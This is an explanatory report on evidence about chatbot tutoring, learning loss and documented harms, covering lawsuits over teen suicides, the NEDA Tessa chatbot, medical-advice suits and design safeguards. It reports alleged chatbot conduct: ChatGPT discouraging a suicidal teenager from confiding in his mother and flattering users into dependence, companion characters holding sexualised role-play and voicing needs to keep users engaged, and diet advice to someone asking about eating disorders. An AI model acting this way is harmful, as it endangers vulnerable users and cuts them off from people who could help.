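Results are better in some other classrooms. Walker and colleagues report on an eight-week trial with 1,423 pupils in Sierra Leone, in which teachers used Gemini's Guided Learning in half their maths lessons. Scores rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 60th percentile. Pupils worked in pairs, and the teacher set the aims and led discussions, so the gain reflects the whole arrangement, not just the chatbot. Pupils who were already stronger at maths gained more.

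In England, *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) compared an AI tutor called Medly with pupils' usual revision for GCSE science exams, which they take at 16. Medly users scored 13.95 marks on average and the others 11.39. But 31% of the 929 pupils who took the first test never took the second, and more of these were in the comparison group. Some of the gap in scores could be due to differences between the pupils who dropped out of each group.

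There is very little good evidence on children under 11. Two American studies of 11- and 12-year-olds found higher reading scores in schools that used an AI reading tool, though the researchers did not assign the schools at random. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* cites only one promising study in primary schools, of a chatbot for word problems. It warns that younger children may check a chatbot's output less, because they are still learning to judge what they do and don't understand.

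### How handing over the work affects learning

Learning depends partly on trying to remember. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) cites experiments by the psychologists Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke in which people studied short passages. Those who tried to recall a passage remembered more of it later than those who reread it, even when rereading had produced better results at first. A pupil who has forgotten how to divide fractions gets this kind of practice by trying to recall the rule. If the chatbot supplies the rule as soon as she hesitates, she loses that practice but may still do well on a test five minutes later. Tests at the end of a lesson could therefore understate the harm.

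Before writing an essay, a pupil also has to plan it by deciding what she thinks, which facts support it and what order to put them in. With a chatbot she can start from a finished draft and only judge whether it sounds right. In one small experiment that Walker and colleagues include, 83% of people who wrote an essay with ChatGPT could not quote a line from it afterwards, compared with 11% of those who had used a search engine or no tool. This suggests that some of the ChatGPT users had composed little of the text, though people can understand an essay without being able to quote it. Microsoft sells such tools, but its review *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025) also warns about uses that bypass the struggle through which people acquire a skill.

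A chatbot can help pupils plan if its makers design it to. In *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, disadvantaged pupils used an AI mentor that asked about their strategy and was not allowed to supply answers. The results suggest that the mentor helped them control their own studying, though the researchers call for longer follow-up.

Clear explanations also make pupils feel that they know the material, an effect sometimes called false fluency. A pupil who can follow every step of a solution may conclude that she could have produced it herself, which is much harder. When 344 pupils aged 14 and 15 in England studied two texts, those who only used a chatbot understood and remembered less than those who took notes, yet pupils preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful. Pupils who feel ready too soon may stop revising.

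Pupils also risk missing the chatbot's errors. GPT Base's error rate in Turkey is out of date, since current models make far fewer mistakes in school maths. But greater accuracy doesn't solve the problem of copying and may make it worse. Pupils have less reason to check a chatbot that is nearly always right than one that is wrong half the time, and they can get good marks by copying its answers without thinking about the homework.

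None of these trials tested the mechanisms separately. There is strong evidence that recalling information helps people remember it, but the claim that a chatbot harms learning by preventing recall is mostly inferred from results such as those in Turkey.

### Does the harm last?

Some researchers fear that relying on chatbots could erode people's abilities, which would be worse than a bad exam result. Sungu speaks of potential "cognitive atrophy", and others of deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of use. The usual comparison is with airline pilots, who may get worse at flying by hand if they always use the autopilot. But the pilots already had the skill, whereas the pupils in Turkey were still learning. The experiment showed that their practice had not taught them much, and a pupil can often make up for that with a week of revision.

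The likely loss depends on how much of their practice pupils do with a chatbot. The four sessions covered about 15% of the term's maths. If pupils never made up the loss, and an end-of-term exam covered everything equally, they would lose about 0.8 marks out of 100 (15% of 5.4). If they did all their practice with a plain chatbot and lost as much each time, they would lose the full 5.4. The loss could grow, because later topics in maths build on earlier ones, or shrink as pupils see their exam marks and change their habits. No experiment has followed pupils long enough to find out.

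The best evidence covering several years is observational. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian et al., 2026) examined 3.2 million interactions with ALEKS, an American maths website, from before and after the release of ChatGPT. It compared word problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, with problems based on graphs, which were harder to enter. After the release, older students spent less time on the word problems when unsupervised. On later supervised questions, their odds of a correct answer fell by about 25% relative to the graph problems. For a student who would otherwise have got 70% right, that is a drop to about 64%.

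A decline in reading could also have made word problems harder, but it wouldn't explain why students seemed to do better on them when unsupervised. Chatbot use fits that pattern much better. The researchers could not see which students had used a chatbot, and the study shows weaker knowledge of particular material, not a lasting inability to learn it. Sina Rismanchian told FutureEd, an education think tank, that the same "cognitive surrender" might be happening in writing and science. The worry is reasonable, but the study has no data on either subject.

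Pupils gained slightly in the two-year Khanmigo trial, but it doesn't test deskilling because they hardly used the tutor and it was designed not to do their work. A direct test would compare, over several years, the unaided work of pupils who rely heavily on ordinary chatbots with that of similar pupils who don't. Such a trial would be hard to run because a school can't stop the comparison group from using a chatbot at home. *StudentBench* (2026) found that adults gained as much from AI as from human tutors, but it tested them only straight afterwards. It points out that by the time a longer study is finished, the AI tutor it tested may be obsolete.

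A recent trial suggests that the effects of optional access can last at least a term for university students. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that the University of Maryland randomly chose 15 of 30 professors to add an AI assistant to their courses in autumn 2025. Those professors' students became less engaged and got lower grades than students taking the same courses without the assistant.

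## What do the documented cases of harm show?

Trials of chatbots usually last a few weeks and leave out people in crisis, so they rarely observe serious harm. Court papers and news reports describe such harm, but much of the detail comes from one side. A complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, contains allegations, each of which the company may admit or deny. If the two sides settle, no judge or jury decides who was right. No judge or jury in the lawsuits below has found that a chatbot caused a death or an injury.

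### From schoolwork to confiding

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria, found his conversations with ChatGPT when they searched his devices, and in August they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Their *First Amended Complaint* quotes the conversations at length.

By his parents' account, Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for help with school. He asked about geometry, chemical symbols and Spanish verbs, and later about universities and the rules for young drivers. Late that autumn he wrote that he felt lonely and had no happiness. The chatbot explained emotional numbness and asked if he wanted to explore his feelings. In December he told it that he found the possibility of suicide calming. By March he was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT and had told it about suicide attempts that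 he said nobody else knew of. They allege that it also discussed methods with him and offered to help him write a note.

The change may have been quicker than this account implies. When Adam described his closeness to his brother, ChatGPT replied that the brother had "only met the version of you you let him see". The American fact-checker PolitiFact places that exchange seven months before Adam's death, which is about when he started asking for help with schoolwork.

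OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times (Insurance Journal, 2025). It also said Adam had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it, and that people he had asked for help had ignored him. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that OpenAI was even blaming Adam for breaking its terms of use.

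The two sides agree on some of this. The Raines' own complaint quotes Adam as saying he had been suicidal since he was about 11, and it describes ChatGPT repeatedly suggesting that he reach out for help. The two sides disagree about the significance of everything else ChatGPT told him. OpenAI objects in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted the chats selectively. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

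The case is still open. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered the courts to handle it together with about a dozen similar ones, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By August another judge had appointed lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports.

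### What a teacher or therapist would have had to do

If Adam had told a teacher what he wrote in December, the teacher would have had to report it the same day to a colleague responsible for pupils' welfare. A therapist would have asked about plans and earlier attempts, agreed with him what to do if the thoughts got worse, involved his parents and arranged to see him again. The table compares these steps with his parents' account of the conversations.

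| Step | ChatGPT did | It did not | It could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the disclosure | Call his messages active suicidal thinking | Change course as the warnings accumulated | See him or notice how he behaved at school |
| End the secrecy | Sometimes suggest reaching out | Encourage him to confide in his mother | – |
| Tell someone | Give details of crisis services | Start any emergency procedure | Alert his parents, since OpenAI had built no way to do so |
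| Arrange follow-up | Offer to keep talking | Insist on urgent care when he played down an injury | Book an appointment or visit him |

The main failure was apparently that nobody at OpenAI saw the warning signs its software had detected. The Raines allege that the software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. A single message can be ambiguous, but a rise like that over four months would worry any school counsellor who saw it.

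Encouraging secrecy is the clearest failure, because avoiding it needed no new technology. After Adam had a difficult talk with his mother, the chatbot told him that it was "honestly wise" not to open up to her for now. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign in his room so that someone would stop him, it asked him not to. Therapists have a duty of confidentiality, but they can normally break it to protect a patient's life.

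Alerting someone else is harder, and the model and the company face different limits in doing it. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI explained that human reviewers read conversations in which users seemed to be planning to harm others, and could contact the police. It said it did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. The company therefore already had staff who could read worrying conversations, but it used them to address threats to other people.

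The privacy argument has some merit. An alert to parents could endanger a child whose parents are the problem, and a teenager who expects one may stop confiding in anybody. Therapists face the same difficulty, but they can talk to the child before deciding whom to tell. OpenAI has since introduced alerts to parents and, as its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes, to a person an adult user has chosen.

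### A companion that stayed in character

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had used character.ai for about ten months, mostly to talk to a character based on one from *Game of Thrones*. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company that makes character.ai. She also sued its founders and Google, which had hired them and licensed the company's technology. She alleged that the *Game of Thrones* character had acted as Sewell's romantic partner and held sexualised conversations with him, and that other characters had presented themselves as therapists.

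When Sewell mentioned suicide, the character told him not to hurt himself, so in a sense it recognised the disclosure. But it replied in the role of a partner who would miss him, and Garcia alleges that the app neither directed him to help nor told her. His parents had noticed that he was withdrawing and sent him to a therapist, but the adults around him did not know how attached he was to the character, which a therapist could have addressed had they known.

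A chatbot playing a girlfriend can't easily end this kind of secrecy, because it would have to drop a role that the user wants it to keep. The company can still interrupt the role-play with a message of its own. On the day Garcia sued, Character Technologies announced a message that would direct users to a helpline if they mentioned self-harm. Neither such a message nor the chatbot could have arranged for anyone to see Sewell the next day.

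Character Technologies offered its condolences and said it took safety seriously. In court it argued that freedom of speech protected what its characters wrote. The judge was not prepared to accept this argument so early in the case and let most of the claims proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether the law would allow a claim, so the ruling was not a finding about Sewell's death. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, on terms they did not make public.

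### A charity's own chatbot

In spring 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, was preparing to close its staffed helpline but still offered a chatbot called Tessa. Sharon Maxwell, a campaigner who had recovered from an eating disorder, tried Tessa and reported on Instagram that it had advised her to lose weight, count calories and weigh herself regularly. Such advice can make an eating disorder worse. NEDA took Tessa down within days and said the chatbot might have given harmful information.

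Tessa had better evidence behind it than most chatbots. Researchers had designed it to deliver a fixed course on body image, with replies written in advance. In a randomised trial with 700 women at risk of an eating disorder, it reduced their concerns about weight and shape. Cass, the company that ran the software, later added a feature that used generative AI to answer questions, so the trial had tested a different product from the one that Maxwell used. Cass's chief executive told NPR that the contract with NEDA allowed the change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that the charity had never been told and would not have approved.

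A helpline worker would have seen a question about weight loss from someone with an eating disorder as a warning sign, asked about it and suggested treatment. Tessa gave diet tips instead, and it could not pass Maxwell to a worker or check on her later. Secrecy was not a problem in this case, because Maxwell made her conversation public.

Maxwell was testing the chatbot and was not ill at the time, so this case shows a hazard but not that anyone was harmed. Thompson said that more than 2,500 people had used Tessa and that the charity had not seen replies like this before. Such replies may have been rare, or earlier users may not have recognised bad advice or known whom to tell.

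### Two medical lawsuits from 2026

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and Altman in July 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking urgent care before doctors treated him for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, according to The News International's *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's health advice led to medical emergency, lawsuit claims* (2026). Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that he also claims the chatbot often mixed its advice with spiritual guidance. If so, he received medical advice and pastoral care in the same conversation, and his trust in one may have carried over to the other.

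In October the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death earlier in the year. They allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine that controlled her seizures, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Reducing such medicine can bring back seizures, which are sometimes fatal, so a doctor who agreed to a reduction would see the patient regularly and be ready to raise the dose again.

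The important disclosures in the two cases, Winters's symptoms and the woman's wish to take less of her medicine, were both medical. If the allegations are true, ChatGPT gave advice where a nurse or pharmacist would have sent the person to a doctor. ChatGPT could not examine them, order a scan or check on them the following week, but it could have urged them to call a doctor.

Both lawsuits accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence, and neither has come to trial. As in the bromide case, OpenAI can point to terms that rule out diagnosis and treatment, but while these terms may matter in court, they don't help a patient who hasn't read them.

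### The suits by nine states

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed their own suit. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the October suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The examples of unsafe behaviour include giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging delusions and failing to discourage suicide. The states also accuse OpenAI of using flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent, and of collecting children's data without proper consent.

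The Raines need to show that ChatGPT contributed to their son's death. A state that sues over misleading claims may be able to win by showing that OpenAI described its product as safer than it was, without proving what caused any death. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states want penalties, damages and court orders requiring OpenAI to change how ChatGPT works.

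Bernard and Hendrix found that the eight states share lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages, so the suits are not eight independent investigations. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that all the states except Arizona have Republican attorneys general. OpenAI replied that its protections for young users were "industry-leading", that no system could be perfect and that policy should apply to every AI company. All nine suits are pending.

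### Drift and long conversations

Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old whose parents have also sued OpenAI over his death by suicide, likewise started using ChatGPT for homework, according to McGuireWoods' *Product Liability & Mass Tort Monitor* (2025), a law firm's newsletter. Users can easily drift from homework to personal problems because the same chatbot is available late at night, after months of patient and encouraging replies. A maths teacher who hears a pupil talk about despair has to pass it on, so the pupil is soon talking to someone else, whereas a user who brings up despair with a general-purpose assistant can keep talking to the same chatbot.

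But two cases can't show that homework leads to confiding. More than half of British children who use chatbots use them for schoolwork, so many of those who later confide in one would have started with homework even if the two were unrelated. To test this, a study would have to follow pupils over time and compare those who first used chatbots for schoolwork with those who first used them for something else.

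The evidence on long conversations is stronger because it includes an admission by OpenAI. In its August 2025 statement, the company wrote that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". For example, ChatGPT might correctly give a helpline number when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that breaks its own rules. The admission is about the product in general, and OpenAI does not accept that this problem explains Adam's death.

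Heavy use would be risky even if the safeguards never weakened. Suppose a chatbot replies well to 99% of messages from someone in crisis, and each reply is independent. Over 300 messages, the chance of at least one bad reply is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. If it replies well to 99.9% of messages, the chance is still about 26%. The Raines allege that by April their son's use had risen to more than 300 chats a day. The chatbot could therefore have referred him to help more than 100 times, as OpenAI says, and also given the worst replies his family quotes.

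The lawsuits concern adults as well as children. In a motion to combine eight of the ChatGPT cases, the plaintiffs' lawyers listed the deaths of five people, aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Safeguards that apply only to under-18s would not have covered the three adults.

The plaintiffs in the Raine and Shamblin lawsuits both blame GPT-4o, which OpenAI had to correct in 2025 because it flattered users. OpenAI reported that GPT-5, its successor, gave over 25% fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. The cases are therefore better evidence of how such failures happen than of how often a current model fails.

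### What the cases can prove

Chat logs are unusually good evidence of what a chatbot wrote. If the quotations in the Raine complaint are accurate, they show that a widely used chatbot could discourage a suicidal teenager from confiding in his mother.

As in the bromide case, though, the evidence can't show how common such failures are. Lawyers choose the strongest cases, and many families never see the conversations. Estimates of how many users show signs of distress don't help much either, since they don't record how the chatbot replied or what happened next.

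The logs also can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. The world suicide rate is about nine per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 80,000 of the 900 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in February 2026 would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. Some would have talked to it about their feelings beforehand. ChatGPT could be raising or lowering the true number, and a few dozen lawsuits aren't enough to tell which.

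To win their civil case in California, the Raines would generally have to show that the product was more likely than not a substantial factor in their son Adam's death. It need not have been the only cause, so his earlier suicidal thoughts do not automatically defeat the claim. A verdict would be a careful judgement about one person, based on evidence that the public has not seen in full. Researchers could not use it to estimate how often chatbots contribute to such deaths.

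The comparison with a professional needs care because it sets what a chatbot did against what a good teacher or therapist should do, and real teachers and therapists miss things. Sewell had seen a therapist, and so had Sophie Rottenberg, who hid her suicidal thoughts from hers. The cases show most clearly that ChatGPT had information that could have prompted someone to act, and that this information did not reach anyone who would have acted on it.

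### What incident reporting would add

Health services collect reports of harm and near misses without waiting for a lawsuit. In the UK, patients and staff can report a suspected side effect or a faulty medical device to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme. General-purpose assistants usually fall outside such schemes because their makers do not sell them as medical devices. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, lists Adam Raine's death, but it relies heavily on press reports and so mostly contains cases that journalists have noticed.

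A useful report would record which version of the model was running, how long the conversation had lasted, which safeguards operated, whether a person reviewed it and what happened to the user. With enough reports, investigators could see whether failures cluster in long conversations or after a particular update. If companies also published how many conversations of each kind they handle, investigators could estimate how often failures occur. Reports of near misses would be especially valuable. If NEDA and Cass had received a report of Tessa's first piece of diet advice, they could have withdrawn the new feature before Maxwell found the problem.

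Reports increase after publicity even when harm does not, and families can't report conversations they have never seen. Reporting might also require companies to keep some of their users' most private messages and let outsiders read them. Even a complete set of reports would not show whether chatbots caused the harm. To find that out, researchers would need to compare the conversations of people who came to harm with those of similar people who did not.

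## Which design measures reduce over-reliance?

Companies have changed their products without waiting for that kind of research. Some changes make users do more of the thinking, some make a chatbot seem less like a friend, and others bring in a parent or another adult. The best experiments test the first kind of change. There is much less evidence about the measures meant to protect lonely or suicidal users.

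### Making people think before they accept an answer

Medicine and aviation use checklists and compulsory pauses to stop experts from acting on a first impression. Psychologists call these measures cognitive forcing. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested them on people receiving AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), before ChatGPT existed. They asked American adults to cut the carbohydrates in a meal by choosing an ingredient to replace and a similar-tasting substitute. A simulated AI offered advice with an explanation, but in a quarter of the questions it overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. The advice appeared at once in some versions, while in others participants had to request it, wait for it or make their own choice first. The table shows how well 199 participants identified the ingredient to replace.

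| Share of answers | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice with forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forced thinking cut the share of wrong suggestions that people followed by a quarter, though people with no AI still did far better on the questions the AI got wrong. Judging from the figures, it also lowered the score from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. The overall score barely changed. As with User A and User B in the invented example, the average doesn't show this trade-off.

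The benefit was also less clear on the full decision, which included the substitute. Over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be chance. The only participants who clearly made more correct decisions when the AI was wrong were those who enjoy demanding thinking. Participants found the forced versions more complicated. The more they liked and trusted the version they used, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong.

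Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested the idea on modern writing tools. An AI showed 214 people its plan for a piece of writing, along with a draft. Before judging whether the draft was ready, some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would change if a key step were different, some did both and some did neither. Looking for assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding mental effort. Doing both may have been no better, or even worse. Yet people thought the question about changing a step was more helpful, so a company choosing between the two by user ratings would have picked the less effective one.

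A chatbot can also make users more cautious by saying when it is unsure. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with words such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right. An impersonal version ("It's not clear, but") had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. The human-sounding "I" may therefore be useful in a warning, even if it is unhelpful elsewhere. But the chatbot has to express doubt about the answers that are likely to be wrong. The models in the psychiatric triage study were highly confident every time they underrated an emergency, and users would soon ignore a warning attached to every reply.

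### Study modes, and how pupils leave them

A tutor has to give a student enough help to make progress without doing the thinking for her. Education researchers call this the assistance dilemma, a term that *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) traces to a 2007 paper by Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven. A tutor can give hints before answers, as the guarded tutor in Turkey did, or refuse to comment until the student has tried. The 2026 paper describes a tool that takes the second approach, giving feedback only on homework a student has already written. This keeps the discussion on the student's own reasoning, provided she wrote the homework herself.

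The large assistants now offer something similar. OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025, Google has Guided Learning and Anthropic has a learning mode for Claude. *Introducing study mode* (OpenAI, 2025) describes OpenAI's version as a set of hidden instructions telling the model to ask questions, offer hints and check understanding. OpenAI could revise these instructions quickly, but accepted that the behaviour would be inconsistent. *TeachLM* (2025) reports that all three products gave away answers and handled confusion badly in dozens of informal tests by hand. The models tested are now out of date, but OpenAI's current help page, *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, still warns that study mode may sometimes give a direct answer.

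OpenAI tested study mode in a randomised trial with more than 300 college students. Students who used it scored about 15% higher in microeconomics than those using ordinary online resources, according to TechDefused's *OpenAI launches framework to track how AI affects student learning over time*. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* notes that they showed no gain in neuroscience. OpenAI's *Understanding AI and learning outcomes* calls the gains "promising" but accepts that an exam can't show how AI affects learning over time.

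The comparison group had no AI, so the trial doesn't show that study mode is better than ordinary ChatGPT. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, unrestricted AI raised scores on an unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations, so some or all of the gain in microeconomics might have come from having access to any chatbot.

Study mode is also easy to leave. Neither parents nor schools could lock it on at its launch, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Launches Study Mode in ChatGPT to Promote Active Learning*. On a computer, a pupil can still usually turn it off by deleting the word "Study" from the message box.

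OpenAI has since made study mode harder to avoid in some cases. Some institutions with an education account can require it for ordinary conversations. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can set Study Hours, during which new chats open in study mode. But OpenAI says Study Hours don't cover existing conversations, Projects (folders of related chats) or GPTs (customised versions of the chatbot). A pupil can still avoid study mode by reopening an old chat or using another company's chatbot.

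The maths tutor in *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (2025) is designed to start with questions but give the full solution to a student who keeps asking for it. This helps students who are stuck, but it also lets others get the answer just by persisting. To tell them apart, the software would have to look at more than the latest message. *TutorTrace* (2026) proposes this for programming lessons, where software could notice that a learner has been passive for some time and step in before the next request for an answer. OpenAI has introduced a similar measure, with reminders that appear when a teenager seems to be using ChatGPT to avoid doing an assignment.

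### What friction costs

Pupils may stop asking a chatbot for help if it won't give them answers. In the Tennessee trial, the typical pupil rarely messaged Khanmigo, which would not give answers. Pupils who have nobody at home to ask lose more when they stop using the chatbot. A university student who wants to understand a subject may learn faster from a direct explanation than from a series of questions.

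How much a chatbot should slow users down depends on how much harm a delay could do. It makes sense to ask a student to attempt an algebra problem before helping, but not to ask a man for his own guess before telling him whether his chest pain needs an ambulance. Asking a patient a few well-chosen questions also takes time, but in Google's trial with Fitbit users it made the list of possible diagnoses more accurate.

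### Making a chatbot less like a friend

The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues is the best evidence that a plainer style reduces attachment. People who used the colder versions were less inclined to see the chatbot as a friend, by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, but found it just as helpful. They also found it more engaging as the month went on. Removing jokes and claims of feeling would therefore make a company's chatbot somewhat less appealing at first, but probably not much less useful.

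There may be a limit to how cold a chatbot should be. Participants could choose to say goodbye to the chatbot at the end of the trial. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5% for the other versions. But a plainer style doesn't necessarily stop people from confiding. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life*, a review of research on chatbots and mental health, notes that human-like features sometimes make people reveal less to a counselling chatbot.

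OpenAI now applies a plainer style to under-18s. Its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the chatbot should not use romantic language with them, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Parents can also switch off its memory and voice mode, according to iPhone in Canada's *ChatGPT for Teens Launches with Study Mode, Strict Parental Controls* (2026). Switching off memory may not achieve much, because it had almost no effect on attachment in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. However, people whose chatbot remembered them saw it as slightly more of a friend.

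### Reminders and breaks

Some American states require chatbots to remind users regularly that they are not human. The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that this may not work, in a paper summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They cite several studies in which people became strongly attached to a companion they knew was a machine. Some users confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or tell anyone. Confiding makes people feel closer, so a reminder could strengthen the attachment.

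Reminding users that a chatbot is not a person could also hurt them. Someone who feels that only the chatbot supports them may feel more alone. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo suggest that, in the worst case, a suicidal user might want to leave this world to join the chatbot. One young person expressed this wish in a final message before dying by suicide.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's paper is an opinion piece, and a single message can't show that reminders cause such thoughts. Some evidence also favours reminders. In the experiment by Kim, Xie and Yang, children felt less close to a chatbot that said AI has no feelings than to one that spoke as a friend. But the children only read a conversation in which the chatbot spoke that way throughout, which is very different from interrupting a lonely person who has used a companion for months. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo would keep reminders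 but want research on when to send them, and suggest that they may do less harm in less emotional conversations.

ChatGPT also suggests a break during long sessions. OpenAI's announcements of this feature, in October 2025 and August 2026, give no figures on how many people stop. A break prompt may have little effect if the same chatbot gives the user reasons to stay. In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users described companions that often expressed needs. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him that she loved him. When another user complained of being tired of studying, the companion turned the conversation to what it said it needed from the relationship.

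Knox and colleagues suggest giving relationships with companion chatbots a natural end. They warn against having the companion die, because children in the 1990s were distressed when their Tamagotchis, a kind of digital pet, died of neglect. But some well-cared-for Tamagotchis grew up, found a partner and left. A companion might similarly leave on happy terms, though the researchers don't test this.

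Parents can impose a stricter limit by setting Quiet Hours in ChatGPT, when a teenager whose account is linked to theirs can't use it at all. This should help a child who chats instead of sleeping. The case for limiting total time is weaker, because loneliness may cause heavy use rather than result from it.

### Working out who is a child

Protections for children work only if the company knows which users are children. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's technology commission, describes the main ways to check age. A service can ask for a date of birth, which a child can make up, or for an identity document, which means collecting sensitive data from adults too. It can also infer age from how someone uses the product. OpenAI does this, and moves anyone it estimates to be under 18 to ChatGPT for Teens.

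Age estimates can be wrong in both directions. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18, and a system recognises 90% of them but mistakes 5% of adults for children. It would put 90 children and 45 adults in the teenage version and leave 10 children in the adult one. A company can identify more children by making the system more cautious, but then it will restrict more adults or ask them to prove their age.

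Parental controls also depend on the family. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens* explains that linking accounts is optional and requires both the parent and the teenager to agree. A child whose parents take no interest or are the problem gets only the default protections.

In October 2025 Character Technologies announced that it would end open-ended chat with the characters on character.ai for under-18s by 25 November, and limited their chat to two hours a day until then. They could still use the characters to make videos and stories. Anthropic said in December 2025 that Claude was for adults only and that it disabled accounts it confirmed belonged to minors.

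Removing chat prevents a character from playing a 14-year-old's girlfriend, if the company has his age right. It also takes a companion away from teenagers who are attached to it, and reactions to a day-long character.ai outage suggest that this distressed some of them. Others may have moved to a different chatbot. Most of the teenagers in the Bangor survey already used ChatGPT, so a ban on one companion service does not affect most of this use.

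### Telling someone who can help

Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI had no way to alert them. The company now notifies parents with linked accounts when a teenager seems to be in acute distress, and it added alerts about eating disorders in August 2026. Some school products alert staff instead, which guidance in England encourages.

Since May 2026, adults who use ChatGPT have been able to name a trusted contact. If the monitoring software detects a serious risk of self-harm, the chatbot tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways the user could start the conversation themselves. Trained staff then review the case, and OpenAI aims to complete this review within an hour. If the staff agree that the risk is serious, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up and asking them to check in with the user. The message doesn't include anything the user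 wrote.

An alert does more than a helpline number because it reaches someone who can visit or call. But the user and the contact both have to agree in advance, and someone hiding suicidal thoughts from family and friends might never sign up. Alerts can also fail. Chakarian's article reports that ChatGPT's safeguards for suicidal teenagers failed to alert parents.

The main objection to alerts is that a teenager who expects one may say nothing. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo make this plausible by arguing that people confide in chatbots partly because a chatbot won't tell anyone. The teenager loses most by staying silent if the chatbot would have persuaded them to talk to someone who could help, such as an aunt. If it would only have offered sympathy night after night, they lose some comfort, but nobody who could help would have found out anyway.

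A school that lets staff read every chat would probably catch more warning signs at first, but pupils might then take their problems to a chatbot that nobody monitors. Companies can reduce this risk by saying in advance what triggers an alert and what it will contain. Parents can't read the chats on a teenager's linked account, so the teenager can still ask about sex or complain about their mother in private.

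### Fewer bad replies or less harm?

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on whether its changes work. In October 2025 it retrained ChatGPT's main model with help from more than 170 clinicians. It had also begun sending emotional messages to models that handle them more carefully, even mid-chat. Some GPT-4o users objected strongly, and Willison (2025) reproduces the company's reply. The table shows OpenAI's reported results. The first column compares the new model with the August version of GPT-5. The second shows how clinicians rated the new model against GPT-4o on difficult conversations. The last gives the share of good replies in an automated test before and after the update.

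| Subject | Fall in bad replies, real use | Fall in bad replies, clinicians' ratings | Good replies, automated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

All three measures show improvement, so the replies almost certainly got better, but how much better is less certain. A reply counted as bad if it didn't fully meet OpenAI's own standard, and the clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so a score of 91% doesn't mean that 9% of ordinary replies about suicide are bad.

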